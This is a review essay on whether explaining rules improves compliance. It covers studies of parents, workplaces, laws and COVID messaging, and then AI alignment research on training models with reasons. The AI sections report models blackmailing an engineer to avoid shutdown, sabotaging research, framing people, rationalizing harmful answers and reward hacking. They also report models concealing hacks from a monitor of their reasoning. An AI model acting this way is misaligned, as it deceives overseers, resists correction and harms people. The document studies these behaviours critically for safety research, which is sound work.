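
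Even sincere acknowledgment may lose its effect over time. The instructor in Montreal was a stranger who met the girls for an hour, and Savard and colleagues say they don't know whether the same style would work for staff who live alongside the girls. A girl who hears every day that her frustration is understandable will notice, after a few months, whether anyone does anything about it.

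## Real rules: families, schools, laws and a pandemic

Most participants in the experiments on reasons and wording met the experimenter once and gave up little by complying. Teenagers live with their parents for years and can lose a friend over a parent's rule. Employees and citizens also have to live with rules they didn't choose. Researchers have studied all of these groups, though they could seldom randomly assign people to get an explanation or an order.

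### Parents who forbid things

In 2009 Bart Soenens, Maarten Vansteenkiste and Christopher Niemiec asked whether parents should stop forbidding teenagers to see particular friends. A ban may backfire by making the friend more attractive. But parents may also forbid friendships because their child already has delinquent friends. So even if teenagers whose parents forbid more friendships have more delinquent friends, a single survey can't show which came first.

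Following families over time helps with this. *Longitudinal associations between adolescent perceived degree and style of parental prohibition* (2014), by Vansteenkiste, Soenens and two colleagues, followed two groups of adolescents, 532 in all. The teenagers described how much their parents prohibited, how their parents went about it, and whether they themselves accepted the rules or felt like defying them. Some rules concerned friendships and others concerned moral matters.

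Suppose two boys are equally defiant in the autumn, but only one describes his parents as controlling. If that boy is more defiant than the other by spring, and the same is true of most such pairs, then the parents' style came before the change in defiance. Researchers can also test the reverse, whether defiant teenagers later describe their parents as more controlling.

Vansteenkiste's team found that how parents prohibited things was related to later changes in teenagers' acceptance and defiance, while how much they prohibited was not. This fits the painting experiment, in which the same rules did most of their harm when an adult phrased them in a pressuring way. Several of the links also ran in the other direction. Defiant teenagers may provoke their parents into making threats, or resentful teenagers may start to hear ordinary requests as nagging.

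Knowing the order of events still doesn't settle the cause. A failing marriage might make parents short-tempered in the autumn and their son more defiant by spring, even if their temper had no effect on him. The teenagers also rated both their parents' style and their own defiance, so a gloomy view of home life could affect both ratings. Van Petegem, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2017), in *When do adolescents accept or defy to maternal prohibitions?*, reduced this second problem by collecting reports from more than one member of each family. Mothers' style again mattered for both moral rules and rules about friends, while how much they prohibited mattered less consistently.

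### Schools and workplaces

Many teachers would start enforcing a phone ban by confiscating every phone they see. According to Vansteenkiste and colleagues, teachers often believe that pressure is a necessary first step and that students will come to value the work later. The same researchers know of no evidence that pressure alone leads students to keep up a behaviour willingly after the pressure ends. That doesn't settle whether starting with pressure and explaining later does any harm. A school could test this by confiscating phones from the first day in half of its classes and explaining the rule from the first day in the other half, then sending in a substitute who ignores phones to see whether students still follow the rule.

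Teachers have the same problem with their own superiors, since many principals introduce new reforms every year. Vansteenkiste and colleagues argue that teachers' readiness to carry out these reforms depends largely on whether they have come to endorse them. They cite a study of a large Canadian telecommunications company undergoing major changes. Gagné, Koestner and Zuckerman (2000), in *Facilitating acceptance of organizational change*, surveyed its employees twice. Employees accepted the changes more readily if they had heard a reason for them, had some choice about how to carry them out and felt that somebody had acknowledged their feelings. The effects were substantial and appeared both within a single survey and from one survey to the next.

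Gagné and colleagues write that the three supports "facilitated" acceptance, but a survey can't fully justify that causal claim. An employee whose job was safe probably found the company's explanation more convincing than a colleague whose department was about to close did, and she had less reason to resist the changes whatever anyone told her. A second survey doesn't remove this difference, because her job may have been safe both times. Kamarova, Gagné and colleagues have since built a model of organizational change on self-determination theory. They complain that writers on organizational change rarely use theories of how individuals change their behaviour.

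A separate line of research covers how people react when someone explains a decision that affects them. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt pooled 54 samples in *To justify or excuse?* (2003). Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought the decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more when the outcome was unfavourable, much as reasons in the laboratory helped more with dull tasks than with interesting ones.

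Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also found that, on average, excuses did more good than justifications. A company gives an excuse when it says it had no real alternative, for example that it had to cut pay because its bank would otherwise call in a loan. It gives a justification when it admits it had a choice but argues that it chose well, for example that it cut pay to buy machines that will keep the factory open.

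This is a difficulty for self-determination theory, because a rationale for a rule resembles a justification much more than an excuse. A head teacher who says that the education ministry requires the phone ban is making an excuse, and Vansteenkiste and colleagues would expect her students to feel controlled. The two findings are compatible if excuses work by removing blame. Employees may stop being angry with a manager who had no choice, and go on cooperating, without thinking that the pay cut was a good idea. A manager who only needs to get through a bad month might reasonably prefer the excuse, but if she needs people to follow a new safety procedure when she is out of the building, it is much less clear that an excuse would help.

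### Would you follow this law?

Legal systems rely on people's fear of the penalties that most laws carry. A team of psychologists and legal scholars asked whether endorsing a law also adds to people's willingness to follow it, in three studies of healthcare professionals recruited online. Participants read about an invented law requiring clinicians to share sensitive patient records so that developers could train diagnostic AI to work equally well for patients of every race, gender and age. They then rated their reasons for following the law and how willing they would be to follow it.

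The autonomous reasons included believing that the law was fair and caring about its benefits to society. The controlled reasons were wanting to avoid punishment and caring about one's reputation. Participants also rated how much they valued inclusion, the principle behind the law. The table shows how each correlated with willingness to follow the law.

| Participants | Autonomous reasons | Controlled reasons | Valuing inclusion |
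|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 150 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 237 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Autonomous reasons predicted willingness strongly every time, while the results for controlled reasons varied widely. But agreeing that "I believe this law is fair, just, and legitimate" is close to saying one would follow it, so some of the relationship in the first column probably comes from people answering much the same question twice. The law was also imaginary, so these results don't show whether people would actually send off a patient's records.

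The last column is more surprising, because people who cared about inclusion were only slightly more willing to follow a law that served it. Perhaps they doubted that the law would work or disliked its effect on patients' privacy, although how much they valued privacy made no measurable difference. A legislator who explains a law by naming a popular value may therefore gain less than she expects. People seem to need a reason to accept the particular law, and agreeing with the principle behind it may not be enough.

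In the third study, the researchers also randomly assigned participants to read about one of three penalties for clinicians who broke the law: a warning, a $17,500 fine or the loss of their licence. The researchers concluded that heavier penalties made people more willing to comply, by about four points out of 100 for each step up in severity. However, this effect appeared only after they adjusted for participants' other answers, including how appropriate they found the penalty. The plain correlation between severity and willingness was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

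The adjustment is risky because people also found heavier penalties less appropriate (−0.32). Comparing only people who found their penalties equally appropriate undoes some of the balance that random assignment creates. Someone who thinks it appropriate to take away a doctor's licence over patient data probably supports the law more than someone who finds a warning appropriate. The unadjusted comparison is safer, and it suggests that increasing the penalty from a warning to the loss of a career had very little effect.

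Heavier penalties also went with slightly weaker autonomous motivation (−0.14), as self-determination theory would predict. But people in the harsher conditions said they valued inclusion less, by the same amount, and it is hard to see why a fine would change that. So the groups may have differed by chance.

None of these studies varied how anyone explained the law. A survey of 156 prisoners in Belgium didn't vary explanations either, but it looked at rules that are among the least voluntary. Prisoners who thought officers communicated the rules supportively had internalized them more, and those who had internalized them more reported a better quality of life. So people can differ in how far they accept even a prison's rules. But officers may be friendlier to prisoners who already accept the rules, which could also explain the link between supportive communication and internalization.

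### A message about social distancing in 89 countries

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists run a proper experiment on a rule that mattered. In 2020 governments everywhere asked people to stay away from one another, in very different ways. New Zealand gave reasons, such as "washing and drying your hands kills the virus". Oregon ran a campaign with the slogan "Don't accidentally kill someone". New Zealand did well in the first year of the pandemic, but it is a remote group of islands that could close its borders, so its success doesn't show that its wording worked.

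Legate, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested the wording directly. Between April and September 2020, laboratories recruited 25,718 people in 89 countries and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group (8,560 people) read an autonomy-supportive article. It acknowledged how hard it is to change one's daily life, explained why distancing slows the spread of the virus, and left readers some choice in how to distance. A second group (8,368) read a controlling article that gave much the same information but used words such as "should" and "must" and some shaming. The remaining 8,790 answered the questions without reading an article.

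All three groups then rated their reasons for keeping their distance. Autonomous reasons included "the recommendations reflect my values", and controlled ones included expecting guilt or disapproval. To measure defiance, the researchers asked whether the recommendations felt like an intrusion or made people want to do the opposite. They also asked how likely people were to keep their distance over the next week, and for how many of the next 24 weeks they would avoid activities such as eating at restaurants, seeing friends in groups and getting haircuts.

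The researchers registered their predictions in advance. They expected the supportive article to produce more autonomous motivation, less defiance and firmer intentions than the controlling one, and the controlling article to do worse than no article at all. The Psychological Science Accelerator, the network of laboratories behind the experiment, called the increase in autonomous motivation "buy in" on its project page, *PSA-CR 003*.

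With this many people, almost any difference is statistically significant, even one too small to matter. So Legate and colleagues also set a minimum effect size in advance. They chose *d* = 0.05, a twentieth of the spread in people's answers, and converted it to a partial correlation of 0.025. The partial correlation measures how strongly people's answers were related to which article they had read, after adjusting for the third group and for differences between countries. They counted an effect as meaningful only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay beyond the cutoff.

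| Average answer | Controlling article | Supportive article | No article | Meaningful difference from the controlling article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous motivation (1–7) | 6.01 | 6.09 | 5.96 | None |
| Controlled motivation (1–7) | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.34 | Lower with no article |
| Defiance (1–7) | 2.79 | 2.54 | 2.79 | Lower with the supportive article |
| Intention for the next week (1–7) | 5.54 | 5.56 | 5.60 | None |
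| Weeks of avoiding places (0–24) | 17.61 | 17.37 | 17.56 | None |

The supportive article lowered defiance compared with the controlling one (−0.064, interval −0.076 to −0.052). The controlling article raised controlled motivation compared with no article (0.096). Neither article changed what people intended to do in the next week or over six months.

The partial correlation for autonomous motivation was 0.034, which is above the 0.025 cutoff and would easily pass an ordinary significance test. But the effect did not count, because its interval ran from 0.021 to 0.046 and the lower end was below the cutoff.

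Whether the supportive article "meaningfully" raised autonomous motivation depends on how the threshold, a *d* of 0.05, is converted to a partial correlation. It equals 0.025 when two groups of the same size make up the whole sample, but only about 0.020 with a third group in the analysis, and the entire interval lies just above 0.020. The choice of conversion doesn't change any of the other verdicts. Either way, the gain was about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, which is a disappointing result for the outcome closest to internalization.

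### What the two articles changed

The effect on defiance is the best evidence for supportive wording, but its weakness is that people who had read an article rated "the recommendations in this article", while those who had read nothing rated social distancing recommendations in general. Readers of the controlling article may have found the article aggravating without feeling more rebellious than anyone else about distancing itself. On average, they were exactly as defiant as the people who read nothing, so the shaming language apparently did not make people more defiant.

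The effect also varied between countries. Legate and colleagues fitted a second set of models that allowed for this, using only countries with at least 210 participants. The average reduction in defiance was 0.24 points, but the effects in individual countries had a standard deviation of about 0.33. If those effects follow a bell curve, the supportive article would have failed to lower defiance in roughly one country in four. This fits poorly with their description of the findings as generalizable. They suggest studying whether people in countries with strict social norms hear such messages differently.

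Legate and colleagues did not plan to compare the supportive article with no article, but controlled motivation averaged 4.34 among people who read nothing and 4.58 among those who read the supportive article. That difference is about 70% as large as the one between the controlling article and no article. Even a sympathetic article that gave good reasons apparently left people with more guilt or fear of disapproval. Perhaps any reminder that they could infect somebody has this effect, however kindly worded. The difference in question wording may also explain part of the increase.

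The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of giving reasons, because both articles defined social distancing and described its implications for public health. Even people who read the controlling article learned something about why distancing mattered. The articles differed mainly in sympathy, choice and pressure. To measure the effect of the explanation itself, the researchers would have needed an article that politely told people to keep their distance and gave no reason.

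### What people already believed

Legate and colleagues found much larger correlations between people's own motivations and their intentions. These are also partial correlations, each controlling for the other kind of motivation.

| | Autonomous motivation | Controlled motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Intention for the next week | 0.433 | −0.006 |
| Intention for the next six months | 0.465 | −0.102 |
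| Defiance | −0.522 | 0.223 |

As self-determination theory predicts, people who valued social distancing planned to do more of it, while those who did it out of guilt or fear of disapproval planned to stop slightly sooner. Legate and colleagues also cite surveys that followed people in Belgium and the United Kingdom through the pandemic, in which only autonomous motivation predicted better adherence later.

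These correlations compare people whose motivations were not assigned at random, so they don't establish that governments should write messages that build autonomous motivation. A man whose mother is having chemotherapy will probably think distancing very important and plan to keep it up for months, while a woman who drives a bus may think it pointless and be unable to do it anyway. We can't learn from comparing them how either would respond to a well-written message.

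Even if the whole correlation were causal, the articles moved people's motivation too little for it to matter. One extra point of autonomous motivation went with 2.76 more weeks of avoiding places, and the supportive article raised motivation by about 0.10 points compared with the controlling one. The expected gain is therefore:

0.10 × 2.76 ≈ 0.28 weeks

The predicted difference is about two days out of six months. The actual difference was 0.17 weeks in the other direction, which was within the range of chance. For the next week, the same calculation predicts a gain of 0.06 points on the seven-point scale, and the actual gain was 0.03. A short text hardly changes autonomous motivation, so the experiment doesn't show that such motivation is useless.

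### Was it a fair test?

Legate and colleagues suggest several reasons why the articles had no effect on intentions. One is that people already agreed with social distancing. Their average autonomous motivation was 6.02 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. This explains the small effect on motivation well, but it works less well for intentions, because people planned to avoid places for an average of about 17.5 weeks out of 24 and could have added more than six.

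The high level of agreement also means that the experiment provides little evidence about the people governments most needed to persuade. Many participants came through universities, social media and the researchers' own contacts, and most felt little defiance to begin with.

People also spent only about two minutes on the articles, after months of seeing hundreds or thousands of other messages about distancing. To check whether this mattered, Legate and colleagues looked separately at the 1,981 people who took part within 30 days of their country's steepest rise in restrictions. In this group, the supportive article did raise autonomous motivation compared with the controlling one (0.117), and it lowered defiance by about three-quarters of a point (−0.217). The controlling article also made people more defiant than no article (0.130). One sentence in the paper contradicts this last result,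 but the detailed figures support it.

These effects are respectable for a two-minute text, and they suggest that wording matters most when a rule is new. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and early participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. Intentions still did not change, but this group's average intention for the coming week was already above 6 out of 7, so a ceiling effect is a more convincing explanation here.

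The readers also had no relationship with whoever wrote the articles and no chance to be heard. A mother who explains why her son can't go to a party can answer his objections and perhaps agree on a later curfew instead. Someone writing an online article can acknowledge that distancing is hard, but can't respond when a reader says his father is dying in another town. Legate and colleagues point out that such people may need practical help before any message can affect what they do.

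This last reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it is less useful to a health ministry, which has to reach millions of strangers in much the way the experiment did. Legate and colleagues argue that small effects on feelings can add up across a population, and they note that health campaigns have an average effect of only about *r* = 0.09. Small effects on defiance may well add up, since angry citizens can make a policy impossible to sustain. Legate and colleagues accept that the effects on intentions are unlikely to matter in practice, even on that scale.

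### Programmes that last for months

If the articles failed because they were short and anonymous, longer programmes with real people should do better. *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 studies of such programmes, with 30,088 participants. The programmes lasted 133 days on average, and most aimed to get people to exercise, while some aimed to improve their diet or help them stop smoking. Deci and Ryan are among the ten authors, so the theory's founders are again helping to review it.

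By the end, the programmes had improved health behaviour by *g* = 0.45, where *g* is a version of *d* corrected for small samples. At the last follow-up, between one week and thirty months later, the effect was still 0.28. Autonomous motivation rose by 0.30, and controlled motivation did not reliably change. These effects are far larger than those in the pandemic experiment, and the first two are effects on behaviour rather than intentions.

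These estimates are probably too large. Effects on behaviour were about 0.57 smaller in randomized trials than in studies without random assignment, so the average for the randomized trials must be below 0.45. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Results varied widely between programmes.

Ntoumanis and colleagues also found that longer programmes did no better than shorter ones. This counts slightly against the idea that the pandemic articles simply needed more time, although even a short programme gives people much more than two minutes of reading.

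Programmes that gave people a meaningful rationale were not reliably better at changing behaviour than programmes that didn't. The estimated advantage was 0.17 at the end of the programme and −0.12 at the follow-up, and either could be due to chance. The only technique clearly linked to better behaviour at the follow-up was expressing confidence that the person could succeed, which supports competence rather than autonomy. Programmes that gave a rationale were linked to better psychological health at the end. But they also tended to have a credible source deliver the information, and once Ntoumanis and colleagues accounted for this, the advantage of giving a rationale was no longer reliable.

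Reasons may still matter. The programmes used about seven more supportive techniques than the comparison groups got, and the researchers who designed them chose which to combine. With 49 studies of behaviour and so many overlapping techniques, a modest benefit from any one of them would be hard to see. Gillison and four colleagues reviewed 74 programmes in 2019 and also could not identify any particular technique that made the difference. They concluded that a combination may be necessary.

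Health programmes also differ from rules. A woman who joins a walking group to lower her blood pressure already wants the result, and nobody punishes her if she stays at home. The instructor has to help her keep going. A teenager whose parents have forbidden her to see her best friend wants the opposite of what the rule requires, and no trial has tested four months of good explanations in a case like hers.

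## What happens when language models are trained on reasons

A developer can train one copy of a language model on a set of rules and another copy on the same rules with the reasons for them, then compare how the two behave. Researchers can't run this experiment on a teenager, who can be raised only once. Few developers have published this kind of experiment. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which explains its rules to its Claude models as a matter of policy and has tested several kinds of training data that contain explanations.

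### Why Anthropic explains its rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a long document about how the company wants the model to behave. It replaced an earlier version that was a list of separate principles. When Anthropic announced the change in January 2026, it argued that to use good judgment in situations no specific rule covers, a model needs to understand why the company wants certain behaviour.

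*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that strict rules make a model more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for someone to talk the model into doing harm. But people can't foresee every situation when they write a rule, so the document generally favors cultivating judgment and tries to explain the rules it keeps. Ideally, Claude would understand its situation well enough to write the rules itself.

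They also think that unexplained rules generalize worse. Suppose a developer trains Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in unrelated conversations.

This worry is reasonable, but the example is about a rule that is sometimes wrong, and explaining the rule would help only if the reason behind it were good. If the company's reason were fear of lawsuits, explaining it would teach the model the lesson that Askell and colleagues want to avoid.

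Their last argument is that values others merely impose can "crack under pressure, be rationalized away", whereas values that someone has examined and endorsed are more robust. They therefore invite Claude to disagree with the constitution, and they collected comments on drafts from several Claude models. But they don't rely on agreement for what they consider most important. They ask Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because training may have given it flawed values. They also acknowledge that if Claude doesn't internalize the reasons for this, they may create the gap between values and action that they hoped to prevent.

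The constitution contains no experiments to support these expectations about how training works, but a team at Anthropic that included Askell published some in May 2026.

### Good conduct with more and less reasoning

The experiments used fictional dilemmas from earlier Anthropic research, in which models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly. In the best-known dilemma, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

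In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Claude misbehaved because its safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, it relied on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous machines.

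They first tried training on dilemmas much like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. Another model checked the assistant's responses and removed any in which it misbehaved. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words and word fragments). The average rate of misconduct across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

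Next, they changed how the assistant wrote its responses by putting an extra instruction in front of each scenario. The most effective instruction told the assistant to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses, which now discussed ethics and values much more. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the training data to 85 million tokens.

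Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". This experiment is their best evidence, because both sets of examples used the same kind of dilemma and showed the assistant declining the temptation. They got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

But the first set also contained reasons. In the one example the researchers print from it, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the example from the better set, the assistant goes through its obligations point by point and plans to object to an unfair performance comparison through proper channels. So the experiment compared brief ethical reasoning with fuller reasoning, and the assistants may also have differed in what they did after declining.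 The researchers could isolate the effect of the reasons by deleting the ethical discussion from the better responses and leaving every action unchanged.

They also improved the results in a way that didn't involve reasons. Misconduct fell further when they trained the model on highly ethical responses to an instruction to be ruthless, which gives no reason for behaving well. Perhaps the model learned more from these examples because the good behaviour in them went against the instruction.

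### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training on examples that resemble a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios that resembled the tests, and Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in them. In situations very different from its training examples, though, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data unlike the tests.

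In their most successful dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval, since attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. The assistant declines to name a threshold. It suggests letting the defences act immediately on their own only when the action is easy to reverse, and explains why the specialist should first find out how an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. No AI in the conversation is in danger of being shut down.

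Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated assessment of misbehaviour. This second result matters because the team tried many datasets on the same three tests, and the best of many attempts tends to look better than it really is.

To make the dataset, Claude drafted a user's question, improved it, and answered it with instructions to follow the constitution. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. The team also tested leaving out either rewriting step.

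| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with fuller ethical reasoning, 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with fuller ethical reasoning, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without improving the questions | 2% |
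| Advice to users, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

Training on the advice without the final rewriting was hardly better than no additional training. The rewriting could have changed the recommendations, the number of facts Claude considered or the tone as well as the reasons, so this result doesn't prove that good reasons make the difference. The original answers probably contained reasons too, since Claude wrote them under an instruction to follow the constitution, and people rarely get advice on a dilemma without some explanation. If so, merely including reasons achieved very little. Better reasons may have mattered, but to find out, the team would have to let Claude rewrite only the explanations in one version and only the recommendations in another.

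The team also reduced misconduct by making training more varied. They took ordinary conversations in which users made harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more complicated background instructions, leaving the requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools. When the reinforcement learning data included these conversations, the model improved slightly faster on the tests. This gain was much smaller than the one from advice, but it came without any added explanation.

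### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried document training, which used texts about the constitution instead of example conversations. Claude wrote these texts in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and some were critical of the constitution. The documents that worked best either imitated ordinary web text like this or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in an essay on their country's constitution.

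Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, reduced the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable to those for the advice data, because they cover only the blackmail test and come from models that had much less training in how to behave as an assistant than the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

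Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI character setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism in ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration described the character's reasons and inner state. The team aimed none of the stories at blackmail or the other tests, so the improvement carried over to quite different situations.

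The stories may have worked by teaching the model reasons for good behaviour, or by changing what it expects an AI character to do. A model that treats the blackmail test as the opening of a thriller may continue it as thrillers usually go, but training on thousands of stories about decent AIs may change how it continues. Another experiment supports the second explanation: Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The team admits that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

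None of these experiments included an equally large set of documents that described the same rules and behaviour without explaining them. The fall from 65% to 19% is therefore good evidence that training on documents helps, but not that the explanations do. When the team rewrote the same content as questions and answers, the models recalled the constitution less well. They guess that a model learns most of its facts from documents, whereas example conversations may teach it only that the assistant makes things up on this subject.

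### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

A model could memorize the constitution without internalizing it, reciting it perfectly but still ignoring it. To check for this risk, Kutasov and colleagues compared experimental models trained on different sets of documents. The models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. The team concludes that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

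This correlation is weak evidence, because some models were trained on more documents than others. Training on more documents could improve both recall and behaviour even if a model learned the two separately. Comparing models that were trained on the same number of documents but recalled different amounts of them would be more informative.

Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with internalization. After document training, models gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained when the team added high-quality answers based on the constitution to the later training, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it. The team takes this to mean that the models had not fully adopted the Claude character. The models may have learned part of the constitution as information about somebody called Claude.

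The team also checked whether later reinforcement learning would undo the effect. They trained four versions of a smaller model to avoid harmful behaviour. Three of the four had already learned from the constitution documents, and these kept their advantage. But the later training rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents described, so it was an easy test. The team doesn't believe that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the training rewarded cheating.

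### The same rules with three different reasons

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to the comparison the Anthropic experiments lack. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small, openly released OpenAI model, on three constitutions with the same five rules. Three of the rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never cheat on an evaluation. The other two were to prefer six particular cheeses and to favour America. The model had neither preference before training, so the researchers could easily measure whether it had learned them. The constitutions differed mainly in the reason they gave for following the rules.

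| Constitution | Reason for not helping anyone cause serious harm |
|---|---|
| Bare rules | None |
| Assigned rules | The constitution assigns this rule to the model. |
| Value-grounded rules | America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. |

Each model learned first from documents about its constitution, then from example answers that followed it, and finally from reinforcement learning in which another model scored its answers against the constitution. Afterwards, both nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. When the researchers asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with value-grounded rules cited benefits to America. So the models had learned the reasons at least well enough to state them.

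The reasons made little difference to how the models behaved. On a set of dilemmas like Anthropic's, the models with bare and assigned rules did harm somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the model with value-grounded rules did harm about as often as the original. Explaining the rules therefore gave at most a slight advantage. Khursheed and colleagues also found little difference between the constitutions on other tests of honesty and misconduct.

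The experiment is a good test of whether any reason at all will help, but it used a poor reason. Most people wouldn't say that helping someone make a weapon is wrong because it damages trust in American technology, and a model could easily conclude that one answer to one user won't affect America's lead. A constitution that explained the rule by describing what happens to the victims might have worked better. The original model also refused harmful requests when users made them plainly, which left little room for improvement on those requests.

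Another 2026 experiment, by Li and others, had a more encouraging result. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Li's team found that explaining the values behind rules, rather than stating the rules alone, made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it. The two results may be compatible, because Li's team tested the models without further training, while Khursheed's team went on to reward theirs for breaking the rules. Explanations might discourage a model from looking for loopholes only until later training rewards it for finding them.

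### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident. For example, a coding exercise may give full marks to a program that passes the tests by cheating. Engineers call this reward hacking. Khursheed and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that had learned a constitution would resist such rewards.

One experiment used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems, and to penalize them for answering the same requests in plain form. Within 60 steps, the share of maths versions to which the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers rose from 8% to 82%. At that point the models that had learned a constitution were at 60%, but after 120 steps they had roughly caught up. The rates for the three constitutions overlapped. A model that had learned a constitution without the rule against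 harm was delayed about as much, so neither that rule nor the reason for it seems to have caused the delay.

The reasoning that the models write out before answering is more worrying. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the original model, which often treated the request as an ordinary maths problem. The 92% combines the different constitutions, so giving reasons for the rules did not prevent the kind of rationalizing that Askell and colleagues expect from imposed values. Part of the gap may be a side effect of the training, because the models with a constitution had learned to discuss it before answering and so were more likely to mention the rules whatever they then did.

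Showing the models the constitution again didn't bring their harmful answers close to the earlier level. In a second experiment, on coding tasks, the models with a constitution also learned to cheat. They still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks that were unlike the coding exercises, so some of the earlier training had survived. The team didn't include the bare-rules model in this experiment, so the results can't show whether reasons helped.

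One step in this training borrowed from deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2024 to teach models to think through the company's safety rules before answering. In 2025 Schoen and others applied the method to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. Khursheed and colleagues report that later training to make the models more capable weakened the effect only slightly. But they also cite Baines and others, who found in 2026 that a small proportion of conflicting examples erased the effects of some early alignment training.

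These studies test how long good behaviour lasts, but not whether reasons make it last longer. A model can also think through a rule before answering without knowing why the rule exists, for example by checking a request against a list of unexplained bans. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. According to the paper, qualitative arguments currently dominate this discussion. Researchers could use such a method to compare models trained on explained rules with models trained on unexplained ones, measuring how strongly the same rewards push each group towards cheating.

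### When written reasons and conduct come apart

Anthropic's researchers disagree about how well alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from advice and stories, because Kutasov and colleagues reported their most successful methods, mostly on older models, while Lindsey described the general experience. But it suggests that the 3-million-token advice dataset is an exception, and that developers shouldn't expect similar results from just any set of well-explained examples.

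A training run at Google shows why a model's explanations are poor evidence of how it will behave. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

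Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and 126 times at the end, matching that 26% rise. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the hacks it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

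Anthropic didn't penalize the model's reasoning in the experiments with advice and dilemmas. The team had switched off the model's private reasoning in those datasets, and the "reasons" were explanations that a user would see. They also measured what the model did in the tests, so the Google case doesn't cast doubt on their main figures, though it does make their sample transcripts less persuasive. After training on the advice data, the model considered blackmailing the engineer and rejected it in several paragraphs about privacy, manipulation and legitimate oversight. A model that had learned only to write such paragraphs could have produced the same text. The evidence that this one had learned more is that it rarely went on to blackmail anyone.

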